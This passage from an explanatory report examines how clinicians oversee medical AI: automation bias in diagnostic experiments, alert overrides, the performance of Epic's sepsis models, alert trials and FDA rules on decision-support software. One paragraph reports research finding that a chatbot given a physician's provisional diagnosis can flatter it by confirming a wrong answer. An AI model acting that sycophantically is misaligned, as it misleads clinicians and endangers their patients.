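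A hypothetical example shows why an independent first judgment may not help. Suppose a physician choosing between two answers is right 75 percent of the time, the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

| AI accuracy | Disagreements per 100 cases | Disagreements in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 75% |
| 60% | 45 | 33% |
| 50% | 50 | 25% |

A physician who disagrees with the AI should usually defer to it while it works well and keep their own answer once it has deteriorated. Physicians who write down an answer first can see that they disagree with the AI, but not who is right. Without feedback, the only clue that the AI has deteriorated is that disagreements have become more common, and a physician who is unsure of a heart sound may attribute this to harder cases.

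This does not explain why the first-judgment group did worse in the last step, where the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues. A misleading cue could have led physicians to the same wrong answer as the AI before they saw the AI's answer, which would then have seemed to confirm their own. The difference may also be due to chance, since the groups were small and Neely gives no confidence interval.

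The mismatch limits what we can learn from the last step. When an AI's performance deteriorates in a hospital, the patient's heart usually sounds the same as before, so a careful physician can still find the right answer. Mismatched cues corrupt the physician's evidence too, as if a recording had been filed under the wrong patient's name. The lack of benefit over the whole study is therefore more relevant to ordinary AI errors than the 13-point gap at the end. Neely also notes that 38 percent of the physicians were still in training and that most real failures are less abrupt. A gradual decline would presumably be even harder to notice.

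In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, all participants interpreted the images before seeing the AI's decision and a heatmap of the areas it was based on. Accuracy then rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. Giving their own answer first therefore did not stop people from abandoning correct answers. The loss was much smaller than the 32 points in Taib and colleagues' experiment, but this can't be attributed to the order, because the readers, images and AI also differed and no group in the radiography study saw the AI's decision first.

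Physicians may include a provisional diagnosis when they ask a chatbot a question. According to *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, this can steer the model toward a wrong answer that seems to confirm the physician's mistake. The paper suggests, as an idea to test, recording the clinician's and the model's judgments separately before either can influence the other.

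Neely recommends that organizations plant known errors among the cases people review and measure how many the reviewers catch. According to Neely, the researchers favor monitoring by the organization, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions. A hospital might notice that its physicians disagree with the AI in 45 percent of cases instead of 30 percent, long before any individual physician is sure there is a problem.

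### Learning from patients' outcomes

Feedback on outcomes might let an overseer discover that an AI is unreliable, and Berger and colleagues found signs that feedback helps human-AI pairs. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 223 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

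The labels were meaningless because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other. At the end, physicians rated its effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
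| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look right. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65 percent of that group would be expected to recover, compared with 48 percent of the others. To notice that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the two groups using only patients who had received the drug. An overseer who follows an AI's treatment advice in a real clinic faces the same problem, since nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

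That cannot explain the results of the second experiment, in which 70 percent of patients recovered whether or not the physician treated them. On average, physicians left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw most of them recover, yet they still gave the drug a rating of 47 for that group.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and had no indication that the classification was untested. Chance could also produce noticeable differences between two groups of 30. But this uncertainty justifies following the AI's labels more than it justifies believing that an ineffective drug worked.

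The experiments had no group with labels from another source, so they do not show that AI was the reason. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, which the sycophancy paper cites, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether they were told it came from an AI or a radiologist. In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes toward AI did not significantly affect how they used the drug, so choosing skeptical overseers might not help much.

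### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

The Kenyan trial that Gupta mentioned measured what happened to real patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi to work with or without an AI system. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The system, based on GPT-4o, checked the patient record as the officer filled it in and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Officers could accept, change or ignore the advice.

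Family physicians reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (95 percent interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote rather than what they did.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned transfer to emergency or higher-level care, and a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of treatment failure with AI were 0.77 times those without it, but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes the possibility of no difference. The adjustment reversed the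 direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 329 patients with AI and 24 without it.

The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Many primary care patients also recover whatever diagnosis they receive, so the benefit of better diagnoses is hard to detect in a two-week follow-up.

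Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts from the trial and judged 92 percent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers fully followed the advice in 19.5 percent of cases, partly followed it in 57.3 percent and did not follow it in 23.2 percent. The experts considered 716 of the officers' 1,000 responses unjustified. At most 42 of those can have involved unsafe advice, so in nearly all of them the officers must have failed to use acceptable advice properly.

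Neglect was therefore a much larger problem than blind acceptance, at least for red alerts. The review did not cover cases in which the AI wrongly showed green and reassured the officer. The trial also could not show what clinical officers added to the AI's advice, because no patients received that advice without an officer.

### Whether AI use erodes an overseer's skill

Bainbridge argued that operators lose the skills they need to take over from a machine. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked for such a loss at four Polish centers that perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, the centers introduced AI that highlights possible polyps. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

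Endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before their centers introduced AI. Afterward, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so the two sets of patients may have differed in their risk of adenomas, or the endoscopists may have been busier in the second period. Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 patients, which is also below the earlier rate. Randomized trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection, so something besides lost skill, such as a change in patients or workload, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. Lost skill could also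 have affected the examinations with AI, and the data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The endoscopists might have become used to waiting for the AI's prompt, and might quickly lose that habit without it. Researchers could check this by randomly assigning endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months and then testing all of them without it. The trial should also test them with an AI that makes errors, because finding polyps unaided is a slightly different task from noticing what an AI has missed.

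### Ranking the remedies

Confidence signals have the best supporting evidence, but it is still thin. In a randomized trial where half of the advice was wrong, physicians who received confidence signals reasoned better. However, the trial combined two measures and used planted errors. Clinicians in the knee study followed bad advice despite a low confidence rating, and Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing confidence. The results may differ because the knee AI rated itself, while other models rated ChatGPT's advice.

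Explanations rank second, mainly because researchers have tested them more often. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians shown systematically biased AI predictions were 61.7 percent accurate. Adding explanations raised accuracy to 63.9 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant. The meta-analysis also found no significant benefit from explanations, so the evidence suggests that they do little by themselves.

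Having physicians make their own judgment before they see the AI's answer comes third. The heart-sound study compared this directly with showing the AI's answer first and found no benefit, but the study's last step was artificial. The procedure might still help where physicians have good evidence of their own and soon learn whether they were right.

The evidence for training is the weakest. None of these trials compared trained physicians with untrained ones, and physicians remained susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of instruction in Pakistan and after explicit warnings in Beijing. These results agree with Parasuraman and Manzey's older review. They give little support to a legal duty, such as the EU's, that relies on overseers being aware of automation bias.

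## Hospital alerts that depend on a clinician's response

The physicians in the diagnostic experiments were already working on a case when they saw the AI's opinion. Hospital alert software instead monitors patients' electronic records in the background and interrupts a clinician when it finds a sign of danger. It can't treat anyone, so it helps a patient only if four steps succeed. The software has to flag the right patient early enough, a clinician has to read the alert and take it seriously, the clinician has to change the treatment, and the new treatment has to help. If any step always failed, the alert would help nobody, however accurate the software was. If each step succeeded 70 percent of the time, the alert would help about 24 percent of the patients it was meant for (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

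### Justified and unjustified overrides

Clinicians override an alert when they dismiss it and carry on as before. A high override rate can mean that clinicians have alert fatigue, or that most alerts are wrong and clinicians are catching the errors. Dismissing a false alert raises the catch rate, while dismissing a true one raises the false-override rate.

Suppose that 12 of every 100 alerts are true. A careful physician dismisses the 88 false ones and acts on the other 12, which is an override rate of 88 percent. An exhausted physician who acts on 12 alerts at random and dismisses the rest without reading them has the same override rate, but only one or two of those 12 alerts will be true.

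Researchers review patients' records to judge whether clinicians' overrides of alerts were appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, covers drug-safety alerts, which typically come from fixed rules rather than AI. Average override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 percent, and reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of the overrides appropriate.

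| What the alert concerns | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Drugs or doses unsuitable for weak kidneys | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

Reviewers within the same study agreed closely, so the wide ranges probably come from differences between studies in the alerts, the clinicians and the criteria for an appropriate override.

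Two of the underlying studies show that the override rate alone is a poor measure of how well clinicians respond to alerts. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care clinicians overrode 60 percent of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts, and 68.2 percent of the sampled overrides were appropriate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2 percent of 4,120 kidney-related alerts, but only 29.4 percent of the sampled overrides were appropriate. If the samples were representative, clinicians wrongly overrode about 19 of every 100 interaction alerts and 55 of every 100 kidney alerts. The first figure may be too high, because the sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Some of their inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

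In the kidney study, prescribers who triggered 20 or fewer kidney alerts in three years overrode 70 percent of them on average, while the 40 who triggered more overrode 90.5 percent. Alert fatigue could explain the difference, but those 40 may also have treated more kidney patients and known things about them that the alert didn't take into account. They triggered roughly 50 kidney alerts each, or fewer than two a month, which seems too few to cause fatigue. If fatigue was responsible, it more likely came from the nearly 200,000 alerts of all kinds that the system produced in those years. Testing whether fatigue raises override rates would require following the same prescribers over time or randomly varying how many alerts they receive.

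### Epic's first sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research associating each hour of delay in treatment with a 4 percent increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

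In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's health system, counting a score of 6 or higher as an alert.

| Hospitalizations, December 2018 to October 2019 | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| Flagged by the model | 6,971 |
| With sepsis and flagged | 843 |
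| With sepsis and missed | 1,709 |
| With sepsis, flagged, and without timely antibiotics | 183 |

The model found 843 true cases and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33 percent. It flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 8.3 for each true case it found. This ratio understates the number of interruptions, because one patient can exceed the threshold many times during a stay. A clinician's response to alerts could not help the missed patients, because the model never flagged them.

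Most of the 843 patients the model did find got antibiotics in time anyway, so the alert had little to add for them. Only the other 183 clearly stood to benefit, or one for every 38 hospitalizations the model flagged. Clinicians may also fail to respond to an alert. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. If Michigan's clinicians had acknowledged the same share at random, they would have responded to alerts for about 24 of the 183 patients.

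Part of the problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, although a physician who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. The commentary reports that the model's performance fell from 87 percent to 63 percent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 percent when they used only data from before clinicians ordered a blood culture. The commentary describes these figures as shares of high-risk patients identified, but they are probably AUC values, for which 50 percent is no better than guessing.

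Epic had reported much better results. A co-author quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* objected that the company's analysis identified sepsis from billing codes, which are too imprecise about whether and when the condition began, though the co-author did not call the analysis wrong. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, compared with 0.63 in Michigan. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that sensitivity within a six-hour window was only 14.7 percent in two Texas emergency departments.

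### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis prediction model in 2022 that each hospital can train on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model found 60 percent of the sepsis cases it could score.

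| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients flagged per true case | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Alerts per case beginning within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if the excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

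The new model performed better than the original at every site. At the same sensitivity, the share of flagged patients who had sepsis was roughly twice the original model's 7 to 14 percent. Its alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a culture or antibiotics.

Most alerts were still false because sepsis is rare. At MetroHealth, the model raised no alert for 96 percent of patients without sepsis. But in 10,000 encounters there, only about 180 patients would have sepsis that the model could score. The model would flag 108 of them, along with about 390 patients without sepsis.

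The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no complete blood count result, because the model is unreliable in that hour without one. The bottom row of the table counts these patients as missed. This is harsh if clinicians could see at once that they were very ill, but the model did not help them.

The study's definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics, so untreated sepsis did not count as a missed case. If an alert prompted a physician to order both, those orders could help the alert count as correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new model came into use, which suggests that this effect was small. Wong and colleagues did not design the study to measure whether more patients survived.

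### TREWS and the value of a prompt confirmation

Clinicians will respond to sepsis alerts under some conditions, as they did with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS issued 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 percent of them, 73 percent within three hours. Its sensitivity was 82 percent, and 38 percent of the evaluated alerts were confirmed cases of sepsis. Definitions of sepsis and of a response differ too much for an exact comparison with Epic's model, but clinicians had better reason to read TREWS alerts than Epic's.

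The best-known TREWS study, published in 2022, compared patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours with patients whose clinicians did not. After statistical adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 18.7 percent lower in the first group, according to the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The review rates the study at serious risk of bias because clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly or slowly, so the result is weaker support for requiring prompt responses than it first appears.

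The difference could arise even if confirmation did nothing. Suppose 10 percent of septic patients die on well-staffed shifts and 15 percent on understaffed ones, and staff have more time to confirm alerts on well-staffed shifts.

| | Patients | Confirmed within three hours | Deaths among confirmed | Deaths among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed shifts | 1,000 | 800 | 80 | 20 |
| Understaffed shifts | 1,000 | 400 | 60 | 90 |
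| Total | 2,000 | 1,200 | 140 (11.7%) | 110 (13.8%) |

Mortality is 15 percent lower among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed promptly, even though confirming the alerts saved no one. Adjusting for staffing would remove the difference, but researchers can adjust only for what they have recorded. Bias can also hide part of a real benefit if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die.

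The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If an hour's delay raises mortality by 4 percent, a reduction of 18.7 percent would require treatment about five hours earlier. Some patients may be treated that much earlier, and an alert might improve care in other ways, but prompt confirmation alone seems unlikely to explain the whole reduction. The commentary on Epic's model describes the TREWS research as a trial that "showed reduced sepsis mortality", but this comparison can't establish that.

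In a before-and-after evaluation, mortality fell by a relative 17 percent after another sepsis model was introduced. The researchers estimated what mortality would have been without it, adjusting for changes in patients, seasons and long-term trends. This avoids comparing fast responders with slow ones, but other improvements in care during the same period could still explain some of the fall.

Randomized trials provide stronger evidence that alerts change treatment than that they improve survival. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients to an AI alert or standard care. With the alert, 68 percent of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60 percent without it. The alert therefore changed what clinicians did, the third step in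 the chain.

A newer Korean study found better outcomes but no clear evidence that clinicians responded sooner. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* followed hospitals that introduced an AI warning system at different times. Among patients with sepsis, 6.7 percent died in the hospital with the system and 9.8 percent without it, a 22 percent reduction after adjustment. If the warnings saved these patients, clinicians should have responded sooner. Antibiotic changes came 2.6 hours earlier and critical care 16.3 hours earlier, but neither difference was statistically significant. Because the study was not randomized, something else that changed at the hospitals may have lowered mortality.

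### The kidney-injury alert trial

Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, causes no symptoms of its own, but it is easier to detect than sepsis because a blood test for creatinine reveals it. Staff still record it in fewer than half of the patients who have it. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested whether alerting clinicians to the condition would help.

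Researchers randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to an alert for acute kidney injury or usual care. A fixed rule detected the rise in creatinine, so the trial did not test AI prediction. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record. Clinicians could use it to add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list or open a set of low-risk tests. Those who responded that they agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis did not see the alert for that patient again for 48 hours.

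| Outcome | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury recorded in the problem list | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Intravenous fluids ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test ordered within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days | 8.9% | 8.9% |

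The relative risk of the main outcome, a combination of worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death, was 1.02 (95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The alert rarely raised false alarms, since only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have had kidney injury. Clinicians also responded to it by documenting more diagnoses and ordering slightly more fluids and tests. The problem was most likely treatment, because kidney injury has many causes and no proven general remedy, and the alert did not recommend anything specific to the patient.

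At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6 percent of patients with an alert died within 14 days, compared with 8.6 percent of those without one (59 deaths against 33). The relative risk was 1.82, with an interval of 1.22 to 2.72. But at the four teaching hospitals, the relative risk was 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06).

The evidence is not strong enough to conclude that the alert killed patients. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but decided to group them by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and some divisions will show a striking difference by chance. The two non-teaching hospitals had only 765 patients, and adjusting for differences between them reduced the relative risk to 1.58. The researchers also looked for ways the alert could have caused deaths, including excess fluids, drugs and fatigue from other alerts, and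 found none.

The result may still be real. The death rate without alerts matched the rate at the same two hospitals over the two years before the trial, so an unusually low death rate in the comparison group does not explain it. Alerts may have distracted clinicians from more important work or led them to do something unnecessary. Wilson and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating, but they also write that the assumption of minimal risk, which had allowed them to run the trial without patients' consent, "proved incorrect". That claim is too strong given their own caution about the subgroup.

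There is firmer evidence that the alerts have no overall benefit. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients and found no reduction in mortality. With alerts, kidney injury was less likely to get worse, and consultations and dialysis were more common. The additional dialysis could have been needed treatment or overtreatment.

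### Fewer alerts, clearer instructions and dedicated staff

The simplest remedy is to silence repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppressed further alerts for eight hours after the first. It greatly reduced the number of alerts, which saves clinicians' time, but the remaining alerts were no more likely to be true. At one hospital, the developers of TREWS responded to clinicians' feedback by delaying the alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. That should make alerts more credible, but it gives up some of the early warning.

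Another remedy is to tell clinicians what to do. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that might make it worse. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler) reports that clinicians stopped more of these drugs, but that outcomes improved only in a subgroup of the more than 5,000 patients. The more specific alert thus changed treatment more directly than the general one had.

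Some hospitals have combined alerts with a care bundle, a fixed set of steps for staff to follow. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, a before-and-after study at a South American teaching hospital, found lower mortality after the program began. More of the later patients had only the mildest stage of kidney injury. The bundle may have kept their injuries from getting worse, but if the alert just detected more mild cases, average mortality would have fallen even without better treatment. A larger randomized study in Britain, which Wilson and colleagues cite, introduced a similar program in stages and covered 24,059 episodes of kidney injury. Patients left the hospital sooner, but mortality did not change.

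The Kenyan trial ranked alerts by urgency as green, yellow or red, which might help clinicians decide which to read first. Clinical officers still often failed to act on valid red alerts. Every officer in the AI group saw the same three colors, so the trial cannot show whether officers would have followed more or less advice without the colors.

Hospitals can also give the first check of alerts to nurses or a dedicated team, which would reduce the competing tasks that encourage complacency. Wong and colleagues suggest bedside screening by nurses and team huddles to sort true alerts from false ones, but did not test either. They also cite a randomized project by Tarabichi and colleagues that sent sepsis warnings to pharmacists as well as emergency clinicians to try to get antibiotics to patients sooner.

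The workload would differ greatly between hospitals. At the thresholds in the 2026 validation, a team at MetroHealth would have had about 14 newly flagged patients a day, three of them with sepsis, while a team in Michigan would have had about 50, of whom about seven had sepsis. If each check took 15 minutes, the team would spend three and a half hours a day on checks at MetroHealth and more than 12 in Michigan, not counting repeat alerts. The Michigan team would also dismiss about 43 of its 50 alerts a day, so its members could become as tired of false alarms as the clinicians they were meant to relieve.

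## US rules for software that advises and software that decides

A sepsis alert and a program that looks up treatment guidelines both advise clinicians, but US law regulates the alert as a medical device and can exempt the guideline program. The maker of a new kind of device generally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and effective. Software that is not legally a device reaches clinics without that review, and the main safeguard is the clinician who reads its advice.

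### Four conditions for avoiding device regulation

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The agency's current interpretation, which is not legally binding, is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Clinical decision support is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
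2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or practice guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, list the data it needs, and explain in plain language how it works and how well it performed in studies. The output should also flag problems with the individual patient's data, such as a missing test result.

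The 2026 version adds that developers should put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) take this and similar changes to mean that FDA expects less detail than it did in 2022. Clinicians are probably more likely to read a short explanation, but it gives them less to check.

### What changed in January 2026

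FDA published the revision on January 6, 2026, without first asking for public comment, and reissued it with a small correction on January 29.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical decisions | Software for them failed criterion 3 | It fails criterion 4, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the advice |
| Single recommendations | Software that gave one answer instead of a list was a device | It still fails criterion 3, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
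| Automation bias | Discussed under criterion 3 | Discussed under criterion 4, as a reason to consider time pressure and the level of automation |

Only the change on single recommendations makes much practical difference. FDA still treats time-critical software as a device. It has also deleted a statement that a risk score for a specific disease always fails criterion 3, and it now includes some risk scores in its examples of software it will not regulate.

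The new boundaries are vague. FDA would leave alone a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but would regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. A developer whose program predicts events over the next month can't tell whether FDA would regulate it. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the guidance defines neither "time-critical" nor "clinically appropriate".

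A deeper problem with the policy on single recommendations is that a wrong recommendation does not meet the condition that justified showing it alone. If a program recommends one antibiotic when another drug is appropriate, a list of options would at least remind the physician that there are alternatives. But Covington notes that the old rule seemed to require a list even when only one option made sense, and adding poor alternatives to a sound recommendation could cause errors too.

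The FDA says that urgency makes automation bias worse because people have no time to consider other information, and cites a 2004 conference paper. That is plausible, but the bias does not disappear when people have time. Errors planted in ChatGPT's output misled the physicians in Pakistan even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and could consult other sources.

### Two recommendations under the test

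One of the FDA's examples of exempt software lists treatment options for a patient with end-stage kidney disease. The software names the practice guideline it follows, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and indicates missing data. The table compares this software with a hypothetical program that shows an emergency physician an 82 percent risk of sepsis and gives no reasons.

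| Criterion | Guideline program | Opaque emergency score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Met | Met if it uses occasional measurements, not if it analyzes a continuous stream |
| 2. Medical information | Met | Met if the relevance of its inputs is well established |
| 3. Recommendations that leave the judgment to the clinician | Met, because it lists options | Not met, because it gives a specific diagnostic output |
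| 4. Independent review | Met, because the reasons are visible and there is time to read them | Not met, because there are no reasons and little time |
| Result | Not a device | Device |

The FDA guidance, transcribed in full in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), lists sepsis alarms as devices. Opaque software can be a device even when the decision is not urgent. In another of the guidance's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, when the clinician has plenty of time. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but it is still a device because clinicians cannot see which data it uses, how representative the training cases were, or what mainly influenced each recommendation.

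The FDA reviews software when clinicians can't check its advice themselves. Otherwise it relies on clinicians to do the checking, so if they don't, patients are protected by neither FDA review nor a clinician's judgment.

### Whether clinicians do the review

Criterion 4 concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. It does not require a clinician to open the explanation, and FDA sets no minimum share of software errors that clinicians must catch.

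Suppose clinicians can detect an error only by examining the reasons for a recommendation. The catch rate d is then the share of recommendations they examine, r, multiplied by the share of errors they recognize when they do, c:

d = r × c

If clinicians examine 30 percent of the software's recommendations and recognize 80 percent of the errors in those, they catch 24 percent of all errors. Clearer explanations that raised the recognition rate to 90 percent would increase that to only 27 percent, while getting clinicians to examine twice as many recommendations would increase it to 48 percent. Much of what FDA recommends would help clinicians recognize errors, but how many recommendations they examine depends more on workload and habit. A physician who received 40 recommendations a day and spent two minutes on each would need 80 minutes a day to review them.

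Seeing a program's reasons also helps a physician catch some errors more than others. A physician can easily see that the program used an outdated kidney test or a guideline for children. It is harder to notice that a guideline doesn't account for patients with a particular rare disease, because the reasoning will look sound. A program's results in studies show how often it errs, but not whether it is wrong about the current patient.

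The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that their software meets criterion 4. Such tests could measure whether clinicians do the review. A developer could plant errors, as Neely recommends, while giving clinicians a normal workload. It could also count how many correct recommendations they reject.

### Diabetic-eye screening without a specialist's reading

In April 2018 FDA authorized IDx-DR, which analyzes photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, to give a screening result without a specialist interpreting the images. Because it analyzes images, it could not have qualified for the exemption, and its maker had to show how accurate it was.

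*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the main trial, which enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 US primary care sites. Clinic staff photographed the participants' eyes for the AI. For the reference standard, professional photographers took wider, stereoscopic images and scans of the central retina, which a specialized reading center in Wisconsin graded.

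| Participants | Number |
|---|---|
| With a usable reference grade | 852 |
| Also given a result by the AI | 819 |
| More than mild retinopathy, flagged by the AI | 173 of 198 |
| No more than mild retinopathy, cleared by the AI | 556 of 621 |

After the researchers adjusted for the extra high-risk participants they had recruited, sensitivity was 87.2 percent (95 percent interval 81.8 to 91.2) and specificity was 90.7 percent (88.3 to 92.7). The AI could not grade the images of 33 people, or 3.9 percent. A clinic would refer such patients to a specialist if new photographs did not help. If all 33 were healthy and the clinic referred them all, the unadjusted share of healthy people it correctly cleared would fall from 89.5 to 85.0 percent.

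The trial measured the AI's accuracy directly, but had no group in which a clinician checked the AI's results. It therefore can't show how many of the 25 missed cases a clinician would have found, or how many healthy people they would have referred.

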